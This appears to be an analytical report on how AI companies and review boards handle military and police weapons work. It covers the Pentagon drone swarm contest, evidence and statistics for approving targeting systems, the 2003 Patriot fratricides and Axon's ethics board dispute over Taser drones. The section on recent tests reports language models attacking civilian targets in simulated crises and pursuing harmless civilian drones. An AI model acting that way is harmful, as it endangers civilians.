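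UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying, "After reviewing this project, we decided not to pursue a bid". That is an odd way to describe withdrawing a bid that had already succeeded. The spokesperson mentioned focusing on work where Google's models are most effective and did not address questions about the ethics review. The review may well have caused the withdrawal, but Google could also have been short of staff. The public evidence shows only that the review came before the withdrawal.

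OpenAI took part through two defence companies that won places after naming it as their AI supplier. Applied Intuition, which makes autonomous vehicles, led one of the two bids. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cited unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. One submission that Bloomberg reviewed placed the technology in "mission control" to help with that translation. On the record, OpenAI said only that its support would stay within its usage policies.

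Anthropic submitted its own proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. The account comes from unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. Claude would have translated a commander's intent and coordinated the fleet. This was a wider role than OpenAI's, but Claude would not have chosen targets or made weapons decisions. Anthropic reportedly thought the design respected its limit on fully autonomous weapons because a human could monitor and stop the system. It also proposed joint research with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon didn't select the proposal, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

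SpaceX and xAI, which were merging at the time, won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm competition with a joint proposal. They were reportedly working on the whole project, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. There seems to be no public information about how either company reviewed it.

If these accounts are right, OpenAI relied mainly on the limits of its component, while Anthropic relied on both its component's limits and human supervision of the finished system. Both arguments have some force, and several defence officials told Bloomberg that they too wanted generative AI confined to translating commands. But software that only translates commands can still start the wrong attack if it misinterprets an order and nobody notices. A reviewer at either lab should have asked whether the operator would see the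 software's interpretation of an order before the drones acted on it. Anthropic also used a narrower idea of autonomy than the Pentagon's, since under Directive 3000.09 a weapon can be autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

The contest was supposed to take six months, but there is still no public result. On November 19 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the orchestrator programme and would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The Pentagon named no winners, so outsiders can't tell whether the OpenAI or SpaceX teams are still competing, or whether any team has reached the phases that involve targets.

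### Google's late review

The Pentagon accepted entries for only 12 days, from January 13 to January 25, and Google withdrew 17 days after the deadline. By then its staff had written a proposal and the government had selected it. Under the rules, companies could join only before the first phase, so one that leaves later may be impossible to replace.

Google could have spotted the problem on the first day, because the launch announcement quoted a senior official saying that the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". If staff had filled in a sales form with a question about connections to weapons, the contest would have gone straight to top management. Twelve days may be too short to test a model, but executives can decide in that time whether they want the company to do this kind of work, provided they are available at short notice. Microsoft's senior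 Responsible AI Council holds quarterly oversight meetings, and a body that met only that often would probably have missed the whole entry period.

In Google's defence, its public-sector business evaluates hundreds of government opportunities a year and can't give each one a full review before the deadline. It may also have made a quick check in January and left the harder questions for later. Entering provisionally is a sensible way to handle a short deadline if the company tells the customer its entry is conditional and sets a date for the final decision. Withdrawing in February was better than withdrawing after troops had begun to rely on the software.

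Google's agreement in April to do classified work for the Pentagon seems less consistent with this caution. It lets the Pentagon use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the contract includes wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't see what users ask the models to do. Google distinguishes between providing access to its models and developing custom ones for the Pentagon, and its engineers do contribute less to a weapon when they only provide access. But a Pentagon team could presumably now use Gemini to build its own voice translator for drones without sending Google's reviewers a request.

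## The evidence a decision needs

The specialists reviewing a request have to gather evidence before anyone can decide on it. The lab, the integrator and the army each hold different facts about the vehicle-hunting drone, and each is likely to hand over whatever is convenient unless asked for something specific, so the reviewers need a list of specific evidence to request.

### What the file should contain

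| Item | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Targets, terrain, seasons and users, and what else the customer could do with the system | "Vehicles", with no terrain or season |
| Test results | Results for the finished drone, with the exact model version it will carry, in places like those where it will fly | Results only for the lab's full-size model |
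| Jamming and deception | Performance with the link cut, with false position signals, and against camouflage and decoys | Nobody on the test team tried to fool it |
| The operator | A picture of the real screen, the number of alerts an hour and the seconds available for each | "There is a human in the loop" |
| Security | Who can change the model or its training data, and what an enemy could learn from a captured drone | Nobody can confirm which version is installed |
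| Means of stopping it | Who can stop it, how fast, and what it does if the link fails | The stop command needs the link that jamming cuts |

The army has to supply some of this evidence, such as the operator's workload. If it won't, perhaps because the mission is secret, the file should record what is missing so that nobody later assumes a favourable answer.

Test reports alone don't show that a system will work in the field. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write that a sound case needs claims about what must be true, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the argument is the weak part for AI agents, which choose their own tools and remember earlier work. Even if nobody updates an agent, the memories it accumulates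 make it a somewhat different system from the one the testers examined.

Richard and colleagues think narrow claims are still provable. "The drone is safe" is too broad to test, but "in open desert by day, it mistakes fewer than 1 percent of civilian vehicles for military trucks" can be tested. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Defense Department and the research organisation MITRE, also recommend building the case around claims, including claims about security and legal compliance.

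A Department of Defense (2024) manual sets out procedures for operational tests of AI systems, and a supplier should ask for the results. Those results may not settle everything. The department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

### How many clean trials are enough

Even if the drone identifies the vehicle correctly in 300 out of 300 trials, its true failure rate could be well above zero. A drone that fails on average once in every 200 attempts has about a one-in-five chance of completing 300 without a mistake.

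If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, no higher than about 3/n. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of completing all n trials without a failure, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, that chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 percent.

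Whether 1 percent is good enough depends partly on how often the army will use the drone. Over 5,000 attacks, a 1 percent failure rate would mean about 50 attacks on the wrong vehicle. Proving a much lower rate takes many more trials. A single failure also increases the number needed, because the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials. A team with one failure would need about 470 trials to support "below 1 percent".

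The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred passes over the same six trucks on one afternoon are closer to six trials than to 300. Engineers also can't use the formula if they retrain the model after each failure and repeat the same trials until there are no failures, because they have then fitted the model to the test.

Often the data doesn't exist. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a web search for pictures of camouflaged military vehicles. The search found only 69 with multi-spectral camouflage, which hides a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, and those covered four types of vehicle. Even a perfect score on 69 independent images would only support the claim that the failure rate is below about 4 percent. Most of the camouflage pictures were also close-ups taken from the ground, while a drone views vehicles from above and at a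 distance.

### Snow and enemies

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the missions, so three thousand desert trials without a failure don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in snow.

A model that scores well on clear pictures can still lose much of its accuracy when the view is obstructed. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch institute TNO, tested how well models that match pictures to written labels could classify 18 types of military vehicle as artificial rain, snow and other obstructions covered more of the picture. For one model, retraining only the final classification step raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. But the retrained model kept an average of only 36 percent of its clear-picture accuracy across all amounts of snow, from none to total cover,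 compared with 54 percent before retraining.

Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before retraining and 32 percent after. Retraining therefore added only about two points in snow, compared with 32 points on clear pictures. The "snow" was small grey dots, so the exact numbers wouldn't carry over to a Norwegian winter, but a buyer who saw only the clear-picture results would have thought retraining had made the model much better.

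Unlike snow, an enemy will look for the model's weaknesses. Suppose one paint pattern in a thousand fools the drone. Random testing could easily miss it, but an enemy who discovers it will paint it on every truck, and the failure rate will go from 0.1 percent to nearly 100. An enemy who captures a drone with the model on board can spend as long as they like searching for such a pattern. More ordinary trials won't help much, so the file needs a report from people hired to fool the drone, including how long they had and whether they had a copy of the model.

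### When half the alerts are false

A detector that does very well in tests can still be wrong in about half of its alerts. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under a drone and 20 of them are military. If the detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles, it raises 19 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 980, it raises about 20 false ones.

If an operator then has to approve each attack and accepts 95 percent of the true alerts, the number of civilian vehicles attacked depends on how many false alerts the operator rejects.

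| Who approves the attack | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Attacks that hit a military vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 20 | About half |
| An operator who rejects 80% of false alerts | 18 | 4 | About four-fifths |
| An operator who rejects 20% of false alerts | 18 | 16 | Just over half |

Both operators would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every attack, and both hit the same number of military vehicles. But the second attacks four times as many civilian vehicles as the first, and is not much better than having no operator. An approval file that records only the presence of an operator would be the same for both.

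The kind of operator the army gets may depend on how much time there is for each alert. If the 39 alerts arrive over an eight-hour shift, the operator has about 12 minutes for each, but if a convoy produces them all in ten minutes, the operator has 15 seconds. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough as AI shortens the time available to intervene.

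The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. If the developer had tested the same detector on 500 military and 500 civilian vehicles, it would have raised 475 true alerts and 10 false ones, and the developer could truthfully have reported that 98 percent of its alerts were correct. Reviewers should therefore ask what share of vehicles in the area will be military, and recalculate the percentage for that mix.

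### Do operators catch the mistakes?

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the best recent experiment with military participants. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 civilians of similar age and education to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

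In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. The rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians after counting only the trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups. These results are encouraging for armies, but they don't prove that military training made the difference, because the civilians took the test three years earlier and the cadets were already better at the task in practice rounds.

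These rates can't be used directly in the vehicle example, because the researchers counted changes of answer. A participant who made the same mistake as the AI and kept that answer apparently didn't count as misled. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who had been right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

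Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This response is sensible if the claim is true, but a sentence in a training course that overstates the testing could make operators accept more false alerts. Reviewers should therefore read the training material as well as the test results.

Other research suggests that over-reliance varies a lot with the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when, for example, paid online workers guessed whether a criminal would reoffend. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. The AI misled them on 1.7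 percent of opportunities, and they missed useful help on 3.9 percent.

None of these studies tested tired operators handling many alerts that are usually right. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate, but the advice in their own experiment was wrong about half the time. A supplier therefore can't take the 80 percent or the 20 percent from the literature, and has to ask the army to run a trial with its own operators, at a realistic pace and with a realistic share of false alerts.

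### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and destroyed it, according to a British accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). Both crew members died. On April 2 a Patriot apparently shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

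Patriot had done its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that at least eight of the engagements had succeeded. But in the same 30 days coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. One false alarm per 4,000 friendly flights would therefore have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles.

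The Army had prepared for a war in which many missiles would arrive at once. Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense in such an attack. MIT Technology Review described how the computer showed its conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator therefore had little basis for disputing them. A test simulating a heavy missile attack could have gone perfectly without showing how the system would behave around many friendly aircraft.

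More realistic tests might not have been enough, however. The electronic system that was supposed to identify friendly aircraft had already performed poorly in many training exercises, but this didn't change what the Army fielded. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the poor results had never led to a proper fix. An evidence file should therefore list each known fault, who accepted it and why.

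The board recommended giving operators more control, but that would help only if they also had better information. The board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with poor links to other radars. The British defence ministry blamed a combination of inexperienced troops, heavy reliance on technology and a lack of equipment that could have helped the troops recognise the Tornado.

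### What recent tests of AI models found

Most published tests of language models in military tasks use written scenarios or simple simulations. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they can't show how often a finished weapon would fail.

A model may do well on a test of the rules of war and still break them in a simulation. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of military rules, the stronger models, including GPT-4o, scored above 93 percent in most categories, while weaker ones mostly scored between 69 and 84 percent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) put GPT-4o and two other models in charge of countries in 90 simulated crises, and all three chose to attack civilian targets. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. They also tolerated more civilian casualties as a crisis went on, which a test with one question at a time would miss.

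*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. When a scenario raised a legal constraint, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended a lawful action 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop did so 31 to 38.5 percent of the time. When the researchers compressed the small models to use less memory, as an integrator might do to fit a model onto a drone, the scores fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent.

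The collapse after compression is the most useful result for a reviewer, because it shows that a lab's results for its full-size model may not apply to the copy on the device. The quality of Claude's decisions also fell, from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale of 0 to 1, when the researchers replaced 40 percent of the facts with contradictory reports. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict. Asking them to reason step by step raised legal compliance by only 2.5 to 5.5 points.

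Small differences between the leading models in this test don't mean much. The judges were AI models too, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 themselves. They followed checklists written by military lawyers, but in a trial of 27 scenarios they agreed with human experts only about 89 percent of the time on average. The gap between the leading models and the compressed ones is far too large for such disagreement to explain.

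Models that work from pictures can confuse objects that look alike. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026), three small commercial models directed a simulated defence against drones, using a still picture of each contact. In 240 games the models almost never attacked a bird, but they often sent defenders after harmless civilian drones. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 134 times in 80 games. The simulation was deliberately crude, and about 70 percent of its contacts were hostile. Over a city in peacetime, nearly all contacts would be harmless, so the share of mistaken attacks could be much higher.

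### Are today's models too unreliable for autonomous weapons?

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that no current frontier model was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using one this way would endanger troops and civilians, but it gave no test results. Public tests lend the claim some support, at least for a general-purpose model that has to interpret confusing reports and choose targets where civilians are present. But those tests used models from early 2026 or before, and labs have since released stronger ones.

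The claim is much weaker if it covers every autonomous weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that some anti-radar and anti-ship missiles have long been able to select their own targets. It is easier for a missile to find a warship in open sea than for a drone to find a truck among farm vehicles, and the missile may not need a frontier model. But simpler AI isn't automatically reliable. *Stop Saying "AI"* also questions whether less than ten hours of footage is enough to train a dependable targeting algorithm.

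The usual reply is that people make terrible mistakes too, so AI errors should be compared with human errors. A rule that always favours human judgment would not have stopped the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

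This reply is right in principle, because refusing a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would lead to more deaths. But hardly anyone has made the comparison properly. Drinkall and Li and colleagues compared models with one another, not with officers facing the same scenarios. The cadets in the West Point experiment got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, and the retrained TNO model got 88 percent of its clear vehicle pictures right. These scores don't show that the model is better, because the cadets were beginners choosing between two answers, while the model was choosing between 18.

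A fair test would give trained soldiers and the weapon the same targets, information and time, and would count civilians attacked separately from enemies missed. It should also include soldiers using the AI as an adviser, because an army that has the AI could use it that way. If soldiers with AI advice make the fewest mistakes, the weapon's advantage over unaided soldiers is a weak argument for removing soldiers from the decision.

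Equal error rates might not be enough to justify approval. An autonomous drone fleet could examine a hundred times as many vehicles as human crews, and at the same error rate it would make a hundred times as many mistakes. Its mistakes would also be more alike. If a model confuses tractors with trucks, every drone running it has that fault at the same time, whereas a pilot with the same fault affects only their own missions.

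Labs and governments could both make their positions easier to test. A lab that objects over reliability should name the task, the conditions and the error rate at which it would drop the objection, so that the customer knows what evidence would satisfy it. A government that relies on the comparison with human error should measure how often its own crews attack the wrong target and share the figure with the supplier.

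## Review boards and their power to refuse

The specialists who prepare an evidence file often work for managers who want the sale. Some companies therefore send difficult cases to a review board. A board matters most when it disagrees with management, but management then has the strongest reason to ignore it.

The best-documented review board in security hardware is the outside ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. The board changed several products over four years, then lost nine of its twelve members in a dispute over armed drones.

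### How Axon's board worked

Axon announced its AI ethics board on April 26, 2018, the day the board first met (Axon, 2018). The board's job was to advise on AI products for police, not to approve them. That day, more than 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups sent it an open letter urging it to rule out live face recognition on body cameras and to give most weight to people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates to join, but most declined, some partly because members had to sign non-disclosure agreements.

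The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes how the board operated. Axon chose the first members, who then suggested new ones for the board to ratify. Axon promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and to explain what data it had used to train its models. Members could send written questions to engineers, and reported that Axon had never refused them information. Axon staff could take concerns to a designated board member or to an employee outside the AI team's chain of command.

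Each of the board's eleven members could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, for a total of at most $165,000 a year. Axon also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a New York University centre that provided the board's staff. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

At the first two meetings, Axon's staff spent so long presenting products that board members had little time to discuss them. Axon then began sending material in advance and scheduling meetings to fit its development timetable. Even so, the board could examine only some products. It got just a short briefing on the Taser 7, for example.

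The Axon AI Ethics Board's advice changed several products. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to develop face matching, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. Axon later adopted nearly all the board's recommendations on a licence-plate reader, the Policing Project reported. Members also objected to a feature for sending material from social media to the police, partly because people could submit faked videos, and Axon disconnected it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. But Axon rejected other advice, and the members knew they had no veto.

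### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The nine board members who later resigned wrote it with Policing Project staff, so Axon might tell parts of the story differently.

The board spent more than a year on the proposal and soon narrowed its review to the use it found most persuasive, which was having a drone carry a Taser close to an armed person while officers stayed back. Officers often use guns in these situations because a Taser reaches at most 25 feet. The board designed the safest trial it could think of, then voted on whether even that trial should go ahead.

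Under the board's conditions, a person would have to make each decision to fire, with no standing orders to, for example, shoot everyone who holds a gun. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the department's policy. Elected legislators would have to authorise the drones, and the public would be able to see video of each incident. Axon would also need a way to disable the weapon if a department misused it.

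At the members' request, Axon paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The review found only three studies that could separate the effect of Tasers from other causes. In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10 percent after officers received Tasers, and gun use did not fall. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of some stronger force, but only in a training exercise where they were in no danger. A British study found that officers used force 23 percent more often on shifts with Tasers, though the Tasers were not assigned at random. These results gave the board little reason to assume that a Taser drone would be used in place of guns.

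In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the drone trial. The four supporters pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a few cities. The eight opponents accepted that Axon would build the safeguards but doubted that police would respect them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. A successful trial in a well-run department would be little evidence of how the others would use the drone.

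The majority objected mainly to the likely customers, so better test results for the drone would not have changed their minds. Axon could have answered them only by showing that it could choose its customers carefully and withdraw the drone from those who misused it.

### The announcement and the resignations

On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was "officially beginning development" of a non-lethal drone to stop school shootings (Fortune, 2022). A gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, shortly before the announcement. Axon envisioned Taser drones in school ceilings, with a remote operator using the school's cameras to find the gunman. The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had not yet explained its vote to Axon.

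Axon told the board shortly before announcing its plan for Taser-armed drones in schools, and members pleaded with the company to wait. They thought the plan was rushed and impractical. Gunmen often wear body armour, which can block a Taser, and Axon later suggested that schools would need openings in their doors for the drones.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they complained that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had opposed the trial, so at least one of the nine must have supported it, and opposition to the drone can't fully explain the resignations.

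According to *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us*, Smith replied that the drone was still an idea, that the board would have a say, and that the former police chiefs on the board had supported the concept. He also regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Friedman answered in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* that Axon would need a couple of years to produce anything, so no emergency justified skipping the board.

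Friedman has the better argument. A few weeks of review would hardly have delayed a product that didn't exist. The review would also have come before Smith committed the company in public, which makes changing course embarrassing. Axon's written promises covered new applications and product launches but didn't mention announcements. A board's charter should require the company to consult the board before announcing a product, not only before selling it.

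Axon paused the project after the members resigned. Resigning got the company to respond, but the members could do it only once.

### The council that replaced the board

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. According to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*, the council looks at "a limited number" of early-stage products a year. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that an Axon executive vice president led the council. The Markup found no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles on Axon's website, and the previous ethics board's reports seemed to have disappeared from the site.

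Axon has since published a report on the council's work in 2023. The following year Axon made the council's annual report part of a wider company publication that also covers an internal team's work. Readers will find it harder there to tell the council's views from the company's than in a report the council writes alone.

In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles. In September it told The Markup that it was still exploring armed drones but had none for sale.

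The earlier refusal on face recognition also proved temporary. The old board had asked for "far greater accuracy" and equal performance across races and other groups, but it hadn't set an error rate or said who would check it. Axon could therefore decide for itself when the technology was ready, and in December 2025 it began the body-camera trial in Edmonton. Axon said it was proceeding "with insights from" the new council, wording that doesn't show whether the council supported the trial.

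### Who sits on the board

The most detailed guide to these choices is *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023). It draws on earlier research and a handful of real boards, and notes that the topic "remains understudied". It has no data on whether companies with one kind of board do less harm than companies with another, so companies should treat its advice as careful reasoning from a few cases.

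| Board | Members | Who they are | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board | 12 in 2022 | Outsiders | Advice |
| Axon's successor council | 11 American and 7 British in 2022 | Outsiders, led by an Axon executive | Advice on a few products a year |
| Google's external council of 2019 | 8 | Outsiders | Advice |
| Microsoft's Aether committee | 20 | Mostly employees | Advice to company leaders |
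| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 | Outsiders | Binding decisions on Facebook and Instagram posts |

Employees who serve on a review board know whom to ask and can often see documents without a special request, but management controls their careers and can dissolve their board. Outsiders can object more freely and may know the people the product will affect, though they take longer to understand the company. For military and police hardware, a mixed board is probably best. It needs engineers who can spot a misleading test, and enough outsiders that the employees can't outvote them.

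The choice of first members can end a board before it starts work. Google named eight people to its external council in 2019 and planned four meetings a year. Employees petitioned for the removal of two members, another resigned, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special committee take the time to choose the first members carefully, as Meta did. Axon's board also faced opposition on its first day, but it took the criticism seriously and kept recruiting. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had signed the open letter, and its surveillance litigation director later joined the board.

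If the company also appoints every later member, it can gradually fill the board with people who agree with it. Letting the board choose its own successors makes it more independent, but it may keep choosing people like its current members, which worried some people at Axon.

Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company be able to remove a board member only for a serious reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for an opinion. Fixed terms also protect members, as long as the company can't refuse to renew those who vote against it. Meta protects its board's funding by paying several years in advance through a trust, so it can't respond to an unwelcome decision by cutting the next year's budget. That board had about $20 million a year, more than a hundred times what Axon could have paid its eleven members in fees, though it also handles far more cases.

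### Advice, delay or veto

A company can give an outside board binding powers by contract, but an internal committee can hardly bind the management that created it. Even an outside board with binding powers can't physically stop a sale, and the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores it is liability for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and its decisions concern individual posts.

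Smith argued that Axon's board should remain advisory because, if it could overrule the company, Axon would have to appoint more people with "pro-public safety views", which would defeat the purpose of having the board. The argument has some merit, since replacing three of the opponents with supporters would have reversed the drone vote, and a company that expects to be bound by such votes will choose its board more cautiously.

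A power to delay avoids much of this problem. If Axon's board had been able to delay any announcement for 60 days, it could have explained its vote and examined the plan for schools, and Smith would still have made the final decision. Axon hoped to have a working prototype the following year, so the delay would have done little harm. A power to delay works less well when a customer needs an answer within days, because a delay may then amount to a refusal.

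For the most dangerous products, such as target recognition on a munition, a company could go further and let the ethics board's refusal stand unless the directors overrule it. Schuett and colleagues suggest one version, in which the directors need the same voting majority as the ethics board. If seven of ten ethics board members oppose a sale, at least 70 percent of the directors would have to support it.

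The charter should also state what happens if the board can't agree or too few members attend. If the board reaches no decision, the company should not sell a weapon, but it could reasonably go ahead with a logistics tool after a deadline.

When management rejects the review board's advice, it should reply in writing before it acts and send both the advice and the reply to the directors. Executives usually think harder about a decision when they have to explain it to people who can replace them.

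### What the board sees, and when

Axon's members wanted to see products before design began, when changes cost the company little and nobody has promised anything to customers. But an early review of the vehicle-hunting drone could not consider its error rate, because there would be no drone to test. A board therefore needs to see a product at least twice, once as a concept and again with test results. It should also review any important new use. Axon's board spent a year studying a police drone for confrontations with armed people, but that work didn't cover drones in school ceilings.

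Management can mislead a board without lying, for example by burying a bad result in a 300-page report. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to combine information from several sources. Members should be able to request original documents and speak to engineers without a manager present. Engineers may also exaggerate problems, so the board should check important claims against the test data.

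Secrecy makes it harder for review boards to get information about military work. A board without security clearances can't read a classified test report and has to trust management's summary. Members with clearances can read the report but can't publish what they learn. The US government grants these clearances in the United States, so the Pentagon has some influence over who can review sales to it.

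When some board members lack security clearance, one solution is for the full board to judge an unclassified description, such as "an armed drone that chooses vehicles in areas where civilians live", while two or three cleared members check that the description is fair. The cleared members must be free to tell the others that it is misleading, even if they can't explain why. This works badly when the problem lies entirely in a classified detail. The cleared members may then have to decide alone, and the company should record that they did so without the full board.

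### Publishing opinions

Axon's non-disclosure agreements let members speak freely about a product once it was public. If Axon never brought a product to market, members had to keep what they knew about it confidential, which is understandable because a competitor could copy an abandoned idea. As a result, outsiders might never hear about the board's most successful refusals. Smith's announcement of the drone freed the members to write about it, and without that announcement much of their reasoning might have stayed private.

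Publishing its opinions gives an advisory board some power, because management has to consider how rejecting a recommendation will look. It can also make executives reluctant to share early ideas. To limit this, a board could publish full opinions on released products and, for other proposals, only a yearly count of how many it supported, changed or opposed. It should have the right to publish without the company's approval, apart from a check for trade secrets and classified information.

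### Why internal audit is different

Someone also has to check that projects reach the board and that staff carry out its conditions. In many industries, internal auditors do this kind of checking and report to the directors instead of to the managers they examine. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends the same for companies that build the most advanced AI models.

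An auditor at a drone company could pick 20 signed contracts and check whether each one went through review, whether the board saw the final version, and whether engineers installed the limits the board required. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the company should sell armed drones. Finding one contract that bypassed the board could be more useful than giving another opinion on one the board had reviewed.

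Schuett warns that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the results depend on the auditors' skill. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how to staff audits and how often to run them. Outside auditors are more independent, but the company has to share sensitive information with them. Both papers adapt methods from other industries, so they give good reasons to try internal audit but don't measure how well it works in AI companies.

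### Google, Motorola and the weapons makers

Google had an internal review structure before its external council failed. In December 2018 it described three levels: a team for first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. This structure has the advantage that the executives can stop a project, but they also answer for the company's revenue, and outsiders rarely learn what they decided. Even the reason Google withdrew from the drone swarm contest is still unclear.

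DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has had an internal review committee. Schuett and colleagues credit it with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This shows that an internal committee can influence how a company releases a scientific tool, but refusing a military customer would be a harder test of a committee's power.

Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor in body cameras, has an internal technology advisory committee. In a 2025 Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado, the company said it could add face recognition to its body cameras but had "intentionally abstained" from using it for proactive identification because of its ethical principles. It did not rule out using it that way later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company abstained because of the committee, legal advice or low expected sales.

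At a weapons maker such as Anduril, Shield AI or Helsing, a review board could do more good by examining particular buyers, kinds of target, and evidence that a weapon works than by debating whether to work for armed forces at all, since the company exists to supply them. Palantir set up an outside council on privacy and civil liberties in 2012, but it only advises. For any of these companies, a description of who reviews a sale and what happens if they object is much more informative than a statement of principles.

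### Do boards do more harm than good?

Critics worry that a board makes a dangerous product look respectable. A police chief can tell the city council that "independent experts" reviewed a drone, even if those experts saw only an early sketch or opposed the drone. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's board, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up such boards was "very problematic". Ryan Calo, a former member of Axon's board, said that law has to be the backstop.

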